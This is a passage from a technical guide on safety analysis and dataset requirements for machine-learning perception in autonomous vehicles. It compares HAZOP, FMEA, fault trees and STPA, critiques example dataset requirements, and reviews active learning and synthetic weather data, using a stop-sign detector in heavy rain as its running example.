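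The traditional guide words need new meanings for data. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) redefines "less", which originally meant too little water or additive, as a smaller amount of data. It also adds "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered, which covers poisoning. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2024) includes guide words for data.

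Qi and colleagues tried their method on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and a neural network to find its dock. They analysed the whole vehicle, then the process of developing the network, and finally the network's layers. The vehicle analysis showed that losing the camera data could make the vehicle wander, so they proposed an acoustic guidance system as a backup. The analysis of the development process showed that labelling mistakes could make the network inaccurate, so they proposed checks on the labels. If a car's dataset contains little heavy rain, a team that analysed only the whole car might add a second sensor without asking why the dataset has so little rain, while a team that analysed only the data might never consider the sensor.

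Applying the six guide words in the table to each of Hawkins's six environmental features, for each of 43 classes of sign, gives 1,548 deviations. At two minutes each, discussing them would take almost 52 hours and would still not cover combinations of features. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) warns that the number of deviations grows quickly, and adds that the results depend greatly on the analysts' ability and on how well they work together. A team can save time by discussing the classes in groups, as long as it keeps stop signs and other safety-critical signs separate.

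### CV-HAZOP

Much of what can go wrong with a camera image is the same for every project, so a team can start from an existing catalogue. In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied HAZOP to computer vision. They looked for deviations throughout a generic model of computer vision, up to the algorithm that processes the image and gives a result. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, nine computer-vision experts worked for a year to produce a catalogue of more than 900 entries, which later grew to 1,469. Each entry lists where the problem arises, the guide word, the consequence and the risk.

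In *Testing robustness of Computer Vision* (Murschitz, 2018), the suggested uses are evaluating existing datasets, combining them and planning new ones. To check the sign detector's test set, a team could proceed as follows:

1. Remove the entries that can't apply, such as those that concern only pairs of cameras, and record the reason for each.
2. Search the test images for examples of each remaining entry.
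3. List the entries without any examples, starting with those that carry the highest risk.
4. Collect or create images for these entries, or explain why the car will never meet the condition.
5. Report the detector's miss rate separately for the images that show each hazard.

Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2017) used an improved version of the checklist to analyse datasets for stereo vision, which estimates distance from the images of two cameras. Zendel's doctoral thesis, *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, uses the checklist to compare the quality of datasets and find gaps that additional test cases could fill. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) also recommends the checklist as a basis for judging how thorough test data are, but warns that results on artificial images are reliable only if the images have been shown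 to be valid substitutes for real ones.

One image per entry would complete the checklist but would not show that the detector can handle the hazard. Showing a miss rate below 5% takes 59 independent images without a miss, so all 1,469 entries would need 86,671 images if each image counted towards one entry. Hawkins's internal test data have about 10,400. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) suggests measuring coverage as the share of catalogue entries that the test data include, but notes that the number of combinations grows explosively. The catalogue has more than a million pairs of entries. A team therefore has to decide which hazards need a measured error rate and which need only an example.

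### FMEA before the data exist

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part could fail and work out the effect of each failure on the rest of the system. They start with a particular part or step, whereas HAZOP teams look for departures from an intention. For a dataset, the parts can be its contents or the steps developers take to produce it.

In *Proposing the Use of Hazard Analysis for Machine Learning Data Sets*, Carter, Chan and colleagues (2023) suggest using hazard analysis to choose a dataset's contents, with the certification of aircraft software in mind. They object that most checks compare the number of images with each attribute to an expected number, without accounting for how dangerous a shortage would be. A shortage of 100 images of tourist signs then counts as much as a shortage of 100 images of stop signs in heavy rain.

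The analysis takes place before the team identifies its data sources or collects any data. The inputs are the hazard assessment for the whole system, the data requirements and the plan for finding sources. For each attribute, feature and source, the engineers ask what would happen to the model, and then to the aircraft or car, if it were missing or wrong. They use the answers to decide what to collect first. Once the dataset exists, they compare it with the analysis and either fill any dangerous gaps, for instance with synthetic data, or place an additional requirement on another part of the system. They report any remaining gaps to the certification authority.

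Changes are easiest to make at this stage. If the analysis shows in March that heavy rain is critical, the team can schedule drives for November. But if the team discovers the gap in a test the following January, it may have to wait most of a year for suitable weather or rely on simulated rain.

Carter and colleagues don't give a complete example of the data FMEA. They illustrate it with rows from CV-HAZOP and leave the expected effect on the model, and its probability, as additional steps. Those columns are the hardest to fill in for heavy rain, because the engineers can't measure the detector's performance before it is built and would have to estimate the effect from an earlier model or from experience. Carter and colleagues also present FMEA as one possible technique and say that others might be more suitable.

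### FMEA of the development process

Schmitt and colleagues apply FMEA to the steps of building a model, as a manufacturer would apply it to a production line. Their ML FMEA divides the work into eleven steps. In the first five, developers request, gather, import and check the data, then prepare them for training. In the next three, they train the model, adjust its settings and examine its performance. In the last three, they put it into service, confirm that it works on unseen data and study how it performs in use.

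The guide lists at least three possible failures for each of these steps, 37 in total, and pairs them with known countermeasures. A template with the failures already filled in gives teams a checklist in a format that safety assessors will recognise. If the detector later fails on the road, engineers can check the template to see whether they neglected one of the listed failures.

Some of the guide's recommendations are a weak match for the problems they are paired with. For delays in importing data, it recommends data quality checks, which wouldn't make the data arrive sooner. For an unsuitable choice of algorithm, it recommends automated tuning of the settings, which may not make the algorithm suitable for the task. A team that copies the template without questioning each row could complete the paperwork without fixing the failure.

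The ratings in the following row are illustrative. Each runs from 1 to 10, and a higher number is worse. Severity measures how serious the effect is, occurrence measures how often the cause arises, and detection measures how likely the existing checks are to miss the failure.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step | Requesting data |
| Failure mode | The request omits heavy rain |
| Effect | The detector misses stop signs in heavy rain, and the car may drive past them |
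| Cause | No dataset requirement mentions heavy rain |
| Existing check | A count of images for each class of sign |
| First ratings | Severity 9, occurrence 6, detection 7 |
| First product | 9 × 6 × 7 = 378 |
| Countermeasures | Add the requirement, compare every request with it, and count heavy-rain images before training |
| New ratings | Severity 9, occurrence 3, detection 3 |
| New product | 9 × 3 × 3 = 81 |

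The product is called the risk priority number, and teams traditionally deal with the highest numbers first. The new requirement lowers the occurrence rating because requests are less likely to omit heavy rain. The count lowers the detection rating because someone will probably notice the shortage before training. The severity rating stays at 9 because a car that drives past a stop sign can kill someone, however rarely it happens. To lower it, engineers would have to change the consequences, for example by making the car drive more slowly in heavy rain so that any collision is less violent.

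The new ratings are predictions until the team has evidence for them. If three later requests still omit heavy rain, an occurrence rating of 3 is hard to defend.

FMEA usually considers one failure at a time. If a summer recording schedule and a filter that removes blurred images both reduce the number of heavy-rain images, an FMEA would list them in separate rows, each with its own countermeasure. Neither row would show that the detector needed both countermeasures.

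### The trouble with multiplying ratings

A failure rated 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection has the same product, 60, as one rated 3, 4 and 5, although the first could kill someone and the second might only annoy the driver. The ratings put failures in order, but a severity of 8 isn't twice as bad as a severity of 4, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. The 1,000 possible sets of ratings also produce only 120 different products.

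In 2019, the Automotive Industry Action Group in the United States and the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) replaced the product of the severity, occurrence and detection ratings in their joint *FMEA Handbook* with action-priority tables. A team looks up its three ratings in these tables to find a priority of high, medium or low. For a high priority, the team must improve its controls or record why the existing ones are adequate. For a medium priority it should do so, and for a low one it may. The tables give the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection.

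| Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 1 | 54 | High |
| 9 | 1 | 7 | 63 | Low |
| 10 | 2 | 9 | 180 | High |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 180 | Low |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 | Low |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 60 | Low |

The methods differ most in the first two rows. Ranked by the product, a dangerous failure that happens often but rarely escapes the checks is slightly less urgent than one that hardly ever happens. The tables reverse this order, which encourages teams to prevent failures instead of adding inspections. But they give the same priority to the two failures with a product of 60, because they treat the more severe one as both rare and easy to catch.

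The example row for heavy rain falls from high to low priority after the countermeasures. Low priority means further action is less urgent, but doesn't establish that the remaining risk is acceptable. The ML FMEA template still uses the product, but a team could add a column for action priority without changing anything else.

### Fault tree analysis

A fault tree runs in the opposite direction from an FMEA. Engineers start with a hazard, called the top event, and work back through its possible causes. They join the causes with logic gates. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. A simplified tree for the sign detector might look like this:

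- **The car drives past a stop sign in heavy rain** (AND)
  - The map and other sensors fail to supply the sign
  - The detector misses the sign in too many frames (AND)
    - The network reads signs poorly in heavy rain (OR)
      - The training data have too little heavy rain
      - Annotators overlooked signs in the rainy images
      - The network is too small
    - The developers release the network anyway (OR)
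      - The verification data have too little heavy rain
      - The test report gives only an average over all conditions

If engineers can estimate the probabilities of two independent causes, p and q, they can calculate

AND gate: p × q

OR gate: 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Suppose the training data and the verification data each have a 10% chance of lacking heavy rain. If the two gaps are independent, the chance that both datasets lack it is 1%. If the datasets come from a random split of one collection, they share their gaps, and the chance is close to 10%. Assuming independence then underestimates the risk by a factor of almost ten.

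Drawing the tree can expose this mistake if the engineers continue down to the root causes. The root cause "nobody required images of heavy rain" would appear under both the training data and the verification data, so one omission could make both inadequate. Having a separate group assemble the verification data, as Hawkins does, reduces this danger, but not if both groups work from the same incomplete list of conditions.

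*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* lists two limitations of fault trees: engineers must know the hazard in advance, and the trees become complicated when there are many data scenarios. The probabilities are also hard to obtain. Manufacturers can test thousands of identical valves to find out how often they stick, but a company may write only a few data requests a year, and different people write them under different conditions. For datasets, the structure of the tree is therefore usually more trustworthy than the probability calculated for the hazard.

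### STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a matter of control. An accident can happen even when every part works, because someone gave the wrong instruction or acted on outdated information. Analysts first state the losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then draw the control structure, which shows who instructs whom and what information comes back. Next, they examine when each instruction, or control action, could be unsafe. Finally, they look for why someone might give an unsafe instruction, or why others might not carry out a safe one.

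In the development of the sign detector, safety engineers send requirements to a data team, the data team sends instructions to the camera crews, and recordings and reports come back. One control action is the instruction to record heavy rain, and it can be unsafe in four ways:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The data team never tells the crews to record heavy rain |
| Given in an unsafe form | The team asks for "rain", and the crews record drizzle |
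| Given at the wrong time | The instruction arrives after the wet season |
| Stopped too soon | The team ends the collection after one storm |

The analysts then ask why the data team might end the collection too soon. The crews may report only the number of frames, so that 600 frames from one storm look like 600 independent examples. The data team would then misjudge the dataset even though everyone had followed instructions and no equipment had failed. The analysis leads to a constraint on the process, such as requiring the team to see the number of separate storms before it ends the collection.

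STPA therefore suits the problem that practitioners described to Gopinath and colleagues, in which a defect passes through several stages that each look correct. An FMEA would include this problem only if someone thought to list the misleading report as a failure of one step. But STPA generates many scenarios without a simple way to rank them, and it takes more expertise. Qi and colleagues consider HAZOP easier to carry out and explain.

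### Evidence that the methods work

All four methods rely on expert judgement, and the published support for using them on datasets consists mostly of proposals and examples. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* assesses each method's strengths and limits and briefly illustrates each one, but it doesn't report a trial in which teams used the methods on the same dataset. Qi and colleagues demonstrated their own method on one vehicle and acknowledge that the choice of guide words is quite subjective. Schmitt and colleagues write that the ML FMEA still needs an applied demonstration, and they planned to publish examples later.

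CV-HAZOP has a firmer basis because nine specialists worked on it for a year and others can inspect and extend the result. But the number of entries measures only how many hazards the specialists thought of, not how many they missed or how often each hazard causes an error on the road.

Experts can disagree about the ratings as well as the lists. If one engineer rates the occurrence of the missing request at 5 and another at 7, the product is 315 or 441. That difference could change the failure's rank in a long list, but the action priority is high in both cases. Teams can reduce such differences by agreeing beforehand on what each rating means, for example by basing the occurrence rating on how many of the last 20 requests contained the error.

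Researchers could test the methods by removing known conditions from a dataset, as Koh and Liang removed the records of 20 children from hospital data. Several teams, not told what was missing, would then each use one method to analyse the dataset and the documentation of how it was made. The researchers would count the gaps each team found, the false alarms it raised and the hours it spent. Each method would need several teams, because a single skilled team could make a weak method look good.

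Until a team has such results, it is safer to choose a method based on the decision the team has to make. HAZOP suits a team that is still deciding which conditions to require, and the team can check its list for omissions against the CV-HAZOP catalogue. An FMEA is more useful once the process steps are known, and a fault tree is worth the effort for the few hazards that could kill someone. STPA is most valuable when several companies or departments share the work. For the shortage of heavy rain, any of the four methods could lead a team to the same easy check of counting the independent storms in the training and verification data before training the detector.

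## Dataset requirements that prevent insufficiencies

If a safety analysis shows that a shortage of heavy-rain images could make the car miss a stop sign, the team has three options. It can prevent the shortage by requiring heavy-rain images before data collection starts. After collection, it can reduce the shortage by adding images. It can also leave the dataset alone and mitigate the effect, for instance by making the car slow down in heavy rain. Hawkins's summary of Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 mentions only preventing and mitigating insufficiencies, so reducing one presumably counts as mitigation. Ordinary software offers similar options. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) divides the methods in ISO 26262 into those that prevent faults, those that find and repair them, and those that stop the remaining faults from causing failures.

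*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) compared reduction with mitigation in a driving simulator. The pedestrian detector, trained on ordinary photographs, never recognised children confidently enough to make the car brake. In normal weather, further training on 1,000 labelled images of children cut collisions from 100% to 0% in the scenarios that had failed. Training on 50 labelled failures had almost no effect. To test mitigation, the researchers left the original detector unchanged and made the car brake gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85%. The car then hit the child in 2 of 25 runs.

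With so few runs, the true collision rate after this mitigation could be as high as 26%. The same simulator produced the 1,000 images and ran the tests, and the original detector had been unreliable for simulated adults too, so part of the improvement may have come from learning what simulated people look like. Preventing the insufficiency would have meant requiring images of children before the first training run, which neither measure did.

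### The parts of a requirement

A countermeasure needs enough detail for someone else to check it. Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, build on a template by Dey and Lee that gives each data requirement an identifier, a description, the evidence to collect and the criteria for accepting it. The template also links the requirement to related data requirements and to the system goal it serves. It has no separate fields for the root cause or the owner, both of which matter for safety. A fuller entry for heavy rain, with illustrative figures, might look like this:

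| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Insufficiency | The verification data have too few stop signs in heavy rain |
| Root cause | The collection request did not mention heavy rain |
| Criterion | At least 59 different stop signs in rain above 10 mm an hour, from at least ten storms |
| Check | Software counts the signs and storms, and someone outside the data team inspects a sample |
| Owner | The head of the data team |
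| Trace | MLR2 and SR1 |

The criterion alone would reveal a shortage only after data collection. To prevent a shortage, the owner also has to compare each request with the list of requirements before the cars leave.

The trace shows what to change when a safety requirement changes. The figure of 59 signs comes from a 5% limit on the miss rate. If engineers tighten the limit to 1%, the team needs 299 signs, and without the trace it might keep collecting 59.

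In Peng and colleagues' example, the head of the data team owns the annotation rules and must approve every change. Having one owner prevents confusion, but someone who has to meet a requirement shouldn't be able to weaken it alone, so a safety engineer should approve any change to the criterion.

### The five requirements for the sign detector

Hawkins wrote five example requirements, DR1 to DR5, and described a check for each. All five leave room for a poor dataset:

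| Requirement | Reported check | What the wording allows |
|---|---|---|
| DR1: images are sufficiently representative of those from the car's camera | The collection camera has the same resolution and comparable performance | Any camera the team considers similar enough |
| DR2: every sign shown is found on UK roads | Staff removed images of other signs | A dataset with no British give-way signs |
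| DR3: each box contains the whole sign, including any hidden part | Staff received training, and someone checked a random sample | Boxes much larger than the signs |
| DR4: every sign in the UK regulations has the same number of samples | Staff counted the classes, merged some and thinned out others | One image of each sign |
| DR5: the data include every viable combination of environmental features | Staff counted images by feature and added synthetic ones | One image of each combination |

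For DR1, Hawkins notes that images should also reflect the camera's position on the car, but the check he reports doesn't cover this. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) recommends comparing data quality, recording conditions and hardware with those in operation, and doing the final validation on data from the actual equipment. The team could mount both cameras on one car, drive past the same signs and set a limit on how far the detector's miss rates may differ.

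Removing German signs satisfies DR2 as worded but leaves British signs missing. DR4 could expose this gap, because a sign with no images has fewer samples than the others. But the count has to start from the list of signs in the UK regulations. Hawkins describes using the dataset's own metadata to find under-represented classes, and that metadata may not list a sign that nobody photographed.

DR3 needs an upper limit on the size of the box. One measure is intersection over union, the area shared by two boxes divided by the total area they cover. If an annotator's box is twice as wide and twice as high as the sign, its intersection over union with an exact box is 0.25. Peng and colleagues give 0.95 as an example acceptance criterion. The team also has to decide how many boxes to sample and how many errors fail the check, neither of which Hawkins specifies.

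The merged wildlife warnings show how a team can satisfy DR4 by changing what it counts, without adding any images. A better requirement would first list the signs that call for different responses from the car, then set a minimum number of images for each.

DR5 requires more combinations than the dataset could cover, but it is also too weak, because a single image of each would satisfy it. The shortage that Hawkins reports is of high levels of rain in general, so a count of that one feature would have revealed it. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) suggests that if very few data match one part of a domain description, that part is probably too narrow. Following this advice can be unsafe, since heavy rain at night may have few images because it is a rare and dangerous condition, and merging it with light rain would hide the gap. Salay and Czarnecki propose that coverage should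 depend on risk, with more examples of the inputs for which errors are most dangerous. DR5 could then require many images of stop signs in heavy rain at night and accept a few of tourist signs in light fog.

### Ten thousand images and a ceiling of 70%

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* offers three example requirements with clearer pass marks:

- **DSR 01:** the real-world test data contain at least 2,200 frames.
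- **DSR 02:** the training and validation data contain at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated.
- **DSR 03:** annotated pedestrians are no more than 70% hidden.

Software can check the number of images in seconds, but the number is weak evidence of their variety. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 10,000 images in under six minutes, so one drive down one street could satisfy DSR 02 with near-duplicates. The paper's case study includes a review step to confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the operational design domain, but it gives reviewers no calculation to check. Its test cases cover only the number of images and whether they have annotations. The team could limit frames per drive and set minimum numbers of drives, places and weather conditions.

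The test cases for DSR 03 accept a pedestrian who is 69.9% hidden and reject one who is 70.1% hidden. They can show that the software applies the 70% limit correctly, but a dataset in which every pedestrian is fully visible also passes. Peng and colleagues instead require at least 5% of road users to be more than 50% hidden. This would detect a dataset with no such road users, but not one in which they are all adults standing behind the same van.

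A rewritten DSR 03 could combine a minimum with a rule about variety:

*The test data shall include at least 100 different adults and 100 different children who are 50–70% hidden, and the same numbers who are 70–90% hidden. No more than five people in each of these four groups shall come from the same street.*

With 100 independent people in a group, the detector can miss one and the team can still show, at 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 5%. The two versions give opposite results for three datasets:

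| Test data | Original DSR 03 | Rewritten DSR 03 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 pedestrians, all fully visible | Pass | Fail |
| 10,000 frames of one adult, 60% hidden by a van | Pass | Fail |
| The 400 people in the rewritten requirement | Fail, because 200 are more than 70% hidden | Pass |

A ceiling on occlusion can still be sensible, because annotators can't reliably outline someone who is almost invisible, but it belongs in the labelling guideline. Annotators could mark anyone more than 90% hidden as "not scored", so that the test doesn't count a correct detection of that person as a false alarm.

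### Verification and validation

According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, ISO/PAS 8800 defines verification as confirming, with objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled, and validation as confirming that the requirements for a particular intended use have been satisfied. A dataset can therefore meet its specified requirements and still fail validation if those requirements were wrong for the intended use. The dataset of fully visible pedestrians passes verification against the original DSR 03 but fails validation for a car that drives past parked vans, which can partly hide pedestrians.

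Documents use "verification" and "validation" differently. Hawkins calls the datasets "validated" when staff check them against DR1 to DR5, which is verification in ISO's sense. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) also calls the results of such checks validation results. A separate justification report covers the requirements themselves and has to show that data meeting them would make it possible to build a model that meets its safety requirements. The guidance adds that data alone cannot guarantee such a model.

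Verification can be largely automatic, since software can count images, find missing labels and compare dates. Validation takes more judgement. Developers can train a detector on the approved data and examine its errors under each condition, test it on real roads, and ask people outside the project what the requirements omit. If the dataset meets DR5 but the detector still fails in the spray behind lorries, and the developers have ruled out other causes, the list of features needs an entry for spray.

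*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* recommends error guessing, in which experienced engineers propose failures that the written requirements may not cover. In its example, a detector mistakes shadows for obstacles, so the team creates or collects scenes with such shadows and adds them to the test data. Adding the scenes only makes the weakness measurable, although the paper presents it as closing a safety gap. The detector still has to pass the tests, and simulated shadows have to resemble real ones.

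### Datasheets and tracing

Checks like these depend on records. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a document modelled on the datasheets for electronic components. The document covers the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, suitable uses, distribution and maintenance. Such a record would help teams that reuse public data. *Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) cites a review of models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays, in which one problem was public datasets of doubtful integrity.

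A datasheet describes what a dataset contains, while a requirement specifies what it must contain. An accurate datasheet can show that no image contains snow, but the gap will remain unless someone compares the datasheet with the operational design domain. The record must also stay current. Peng and colleagues propose labelling each annotated batch with the version of the rules used, so a team can find the affected images if a rule turns out to be wrong.

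Rabe proposes a formal way to make the comparison. He represents the operational design domain as a set of scenarios, each combining the car's motion, other moving objects and the surroundings, and uses logical rules to exclude impossible ones. A support function then links each scenario to the data that show it:

support(s) = all images in the dataset that match scenario s

Counting the images that match a scenario then shows whether it has any, or enough. Tracing in the other direction, from images to scenarios, finds images that match no scenario. Rabe suggests removing data that the domain doesn't need, which would make training cheaper, but for safety someone should look at those images first. If the camera cars recorded spray on an ordinary British motorway and no scenario includes it, the scenarios are incomplete, and deleting the images would remove the evidence of the gap.

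There is little evidence of how well these methods work in practice. Peng and colleagues report that their method addresses at least one cause of each of 18 types of annotation error, but they reached this result by matching the method's features to a list of causes, without a trial. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) cites a survey that found that requirements methods for machine learning are generally weakly evaluated.

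### Conditions that nobody foresaw

Critics can object that a requirement covers only what its writers thought of. Salay and Czarnecki largely agree, arguing that no one can completely specify a category such as "pedestrian". A standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is very probably a pedestrian, but this description leaves out someone in a wheelchair. A training set cannot replace the specification either, because it is always incomplete and may not be representative.

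One recommendation is to write the strongest partial specification possible, together with requirements for the dataset. A partial specification can include invariants, which state that certain changes to the input should not change the output. For example, "a stop sign remains a stop sign whatever is behind it" covers backgrounds that nobody has listed, and developers can test it with random backgrounds. But someone still has to realize that the background might matter.

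Teams can also revise requirements as they learn. Bennaceur and colleagues used software to search for simulated scenes in which the car failed, grouped the failures and used them to change the data, the model, the braking or the requirements. For example, failures in fog showed that the researchers had not defined the visibility in which the car was meant to work. Hawkins also expects several rounds of revision and suggests that a team might renegotiate how much fog the system has to handle.

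Revision doesn't fully answer the objection. Bennaceur and colleagues' search varied only the features they gave it, and they don't claim that it finds every failure or that repeated revision will eventually satisfy the requirements. For open-ended uses, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) accepts that a review of coverage can never be conclusive, and calls for a strategy for handling new situations during operation, such as logging them.

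Logging helps with later encounters but not the first, and a large fleet could encounter a rare condition several times before anyone reads the first log. Where an error could kill someone, the team also needs a mitigation that doesn't depend on a list of conditions. One example is braking gently when the detector's confidence is low, whatever the cause. This gives no protection when the detector outputs nothing or when its output is wrong but has high confidence.

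## Repairing a dataset with new, synthetic and reweighted data

Hawkins's developers discovered only after collecting their images that too few showed heavy rain. A team in that position can record more real rain, generate synthetic rain images, give its existing rainy images more weight, or train the model to do as well as possible on the subgroup where it performs worst. New recordings add information about real rain, while synthetic images add only what the generator can reproduce. Reweighting and worst-subgroup training add no images, so they can't help if the dataset has no rain at all.

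### Collecting more of what fails

Random collection fills rare gaps slowly. If heavy rain appears in one image in 10,000, annotators who label another 100,000 random images will find about ten. In active learning, the current model helps to choose the images. Developers run it on a large unlabelled collection, send the images it is least certain about to annotators, retrain it and repeat. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy:

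uncertainty = −(sum over all classes of p × ln p)

where p is the probability the model gives to a class. An image that the model rates 50% stop sign and 50% no-entry sign scores 0.69, and one that it rates 99% and 1% scores 0.06. The highest-scoring images may be 20 frames of the same dirty sign, so the team should limit how many it takes from each sign or storm.

Companies with cars on the road run a similar loop, which *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* calls a data flywheel. Software flags probable mistakes, annotators relabel those cases, and developers retrain the model and send it back to the cars. According to the paper, Tesla had fed more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving into its loop by early 2026, and Waymo used a separate "critic" model to find poor driving in over 100 million driverless miles. These figures measure the size of the search but don't show how many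 gaps it closed. A hospital could likewise search its archive for X-rays that resemble known failures.

*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025), an NVIDIA project, searched unlabelled recordings for sharp left turns and for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians, because its 135,000 training clips had too few of either. It found 1,000 clips, kept 400 for testing and used the other 600 for training, along with up to 3,000 synthetic versions in different weather. The synthetic clips reduced the error in the car's predicted path by 11% around vulnerable road users and 7% on left turns, and hardly changed it in general driving. All the models compared were trained on the 600 real clips, so the results don't show how much the search itself helped. The test clips came from the same search, so they can't show what it missed.

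The loop collects only the cases that set off its trigger. Suppose a fleet's detector misses 400 stop signs in heavy rain, giving a low-confidence detection for 100 of them and no output for the other 300. A trigger based on uncertainty will find only the 100. After retraining on those, the trigger will fire less often, which looks like progress even if the detector still misses the other 300.

Other triggers can catch some of these silent misses. For example, one can compare the detector's output with a map, and another can record where a human driver braked for a sign the detector hadn't reported. The overlap between two triggers gives a rough estimate of the total number of misses. If the map reveals 200 misses, the drivers' braking reveals 150, and 75 appear in both lists, the estimate is 200 × 150 / 75 = 400. This calculation assumes that the triggers work independently. The estimate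 will be too low if both tend to miss the same signs, such as a new sign behind a branch, which may be absent from the map and hidden from drivers.

### Artificial weather

The cheapest synthetic images are altered copies of real ones. Developers darken, blur or draw rain on an image and keep its labels. For fog, they can use a physical formula:

foggy pixel = clear pixel × t + brightness of the fog × (1 − t)

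t = e^(−3d/V)

Here d is the distance to the object, V is the visibility, and t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) applied this formula to 270,000 clear daytime images, using a neural network to estimate the distances. It kept the original labels, which is risky in dense fog. With a visibility of 150 metres, 20% of the light from a sign 80 metres away reaches the camera, but with a visibility of 50 metres, less than 1% does. Keeping the sign's label at 50 metres' visibility would train a detector to report an object that isn't visible in the image, perhaps by relying on the surroundings.

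Hawkins describes simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. Rain is harder to describe with a formula because it also causes drops on the lens, spray behind lorries and reflections on the road.

Simulators build the whole scene from 3D models, so they can replay exactly the same scene in different weather. *FogDrive* (2026) contains about 660 scenes from the CARLA driving simulator, each in clear air and three densities of fog. On real roads, fog also tends to bring different light and traffic, which makes it hard to tell how much of a detector's drop in performance is due to the fog. In *FogDrive* only the fog changes, although the fog is simulated.

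World models, large video generators trained on recordings, can produce more realistic scenes. The *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* pipeline starts with the road map and the labelled vehicle positions from a real clip. A language model rewrites the clip's description for new weather or a different time of day, and the generator produces a video with the same layout. Another model then rejects videos with visible defects, about 3% of the total. The table gives results for a lane detector tested on real clips. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real lanes found. In every round of training, each synthetic method supplied as many clips as the real data did.

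| Training data | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 real clips | 0.458 | 0.524 | 0.547 |
| Real clips and simple image transformations | 0.483 | 0.551 | 0.558 |
| Real clips and generated video | 0.506 | 0.572 | 0.581 |

Simple transformations achieved about half of the generator's gain in rain and fog, and a third of it at night. Synthetic clips also helped less as the amount of real data grew. When half the clips were synthetic, the F1 score in fog rose by 9.4% with 2,000 real clips but by only 2.4% with 20,000.

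Part of the gain over real data alone may come from longer training. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier studies trained models on synthetic data and then on real data, but gave the comparison model only the real-data stage. In its tests, a detector trained on real images alone reached a mean average precision of 34.5%. Adding synthetic data from two earlier generators, with twice as much training, raised this to 37.1% and 38.1%, but doubling the training on real images alone raised it to 38.4%. The lane experiment also doubled the amount of training, because it added an equal number of synthetic clips to each round. Its comparison between generated video and simple transformations is fairer, because both added the same number of clips.

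Zeng and colleagues did better by inserting 3D objects, such as buses, into existing scenes. With only 420 such samples, the detector reached 38.7% after the doubled training. On larger images, the samples added 4.6 points after normal training but 1.4 after three times as much training. Objects pasted in without realistic shadows and reflections gave no improvement after the longest training. Objects placed close to the camera helped less than distant ones, probably because the close ones hid other vehicles.

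### Testing on the generator's own fog

Mohamed and Huang found that a detector can improve on images with synthetic fog without improving on images with real fog, so a test on synthetic images can be misleading. They trained the same detector on clear images, on fog with a visibility of 150 metres, and on a mixture of five fog densities, then measured its mean average precision on three kinds of test image.

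| Training images | Clear test images | Simulated fog, 150 m | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.335 | 0.264 | 0.065 |
| Fog, one density | 0.293 | 0.319 | 0.063 |
| Fog, five densities | 0.308 | 0.319 | 0.059 |

Training on fog improved the score by 21% in simulated fog, but in real fog the detector trained without fog did slightly better than the other two. A team that tested only on simulated fog would have recorded the gap as fixed. The study's main finding, that mixing fog densities lets a team use 25% fewer images, also comes from simulated fog.

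The real images came from another dataset, with a different camera and different roads, which helps to explain why all three scores are so low. A detector trained on only about 800 of those real foggy images scored 0.255 on others from the same dataset, but it had also learned from images with the same camera and roads. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) reports a better result when the training and test images came from the same dataset. A model that assigns each pixel to a class was trained on real clear images and synthetic fog, rain, snow and night. It scored 78.57% on real images of bad conditions, higher than before this training. Synthetic weather may therefore work better when weather is the main difference between the training images and the road.

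A realistic appearance is weak evidence that an image will help training. Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people pairs of foggy images, and the viewers preferred the new method's fog to an older method's in 93% of 440 comparisons. But detectors trained on the older method's fog and then on real fog scored at least as well, at 0.279 compared with 0.272 for the new method's best version, a difference well within the variation between runs. Random checks of the generated rain by Hawkins's staff can therefore catch gross errors, such as a sign whose wording has changed, but they don't show that the detector will learn to read signs in real rain.

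Mohamed and Huang also tried training detectors on simulated fog before real fog. With the usual learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the network's weights, detectors first trained on the 270,000 images scored lower than one trained only on real fog (0.245 and 0.249 against 0.255). Raising the rate tenfold gave 0.257 and 0.261. However, they chose the higher rate based on its results on the test images, and the detector trained only on real fog still used the usual rate, so the small improvement may not be due to the simulated fog.

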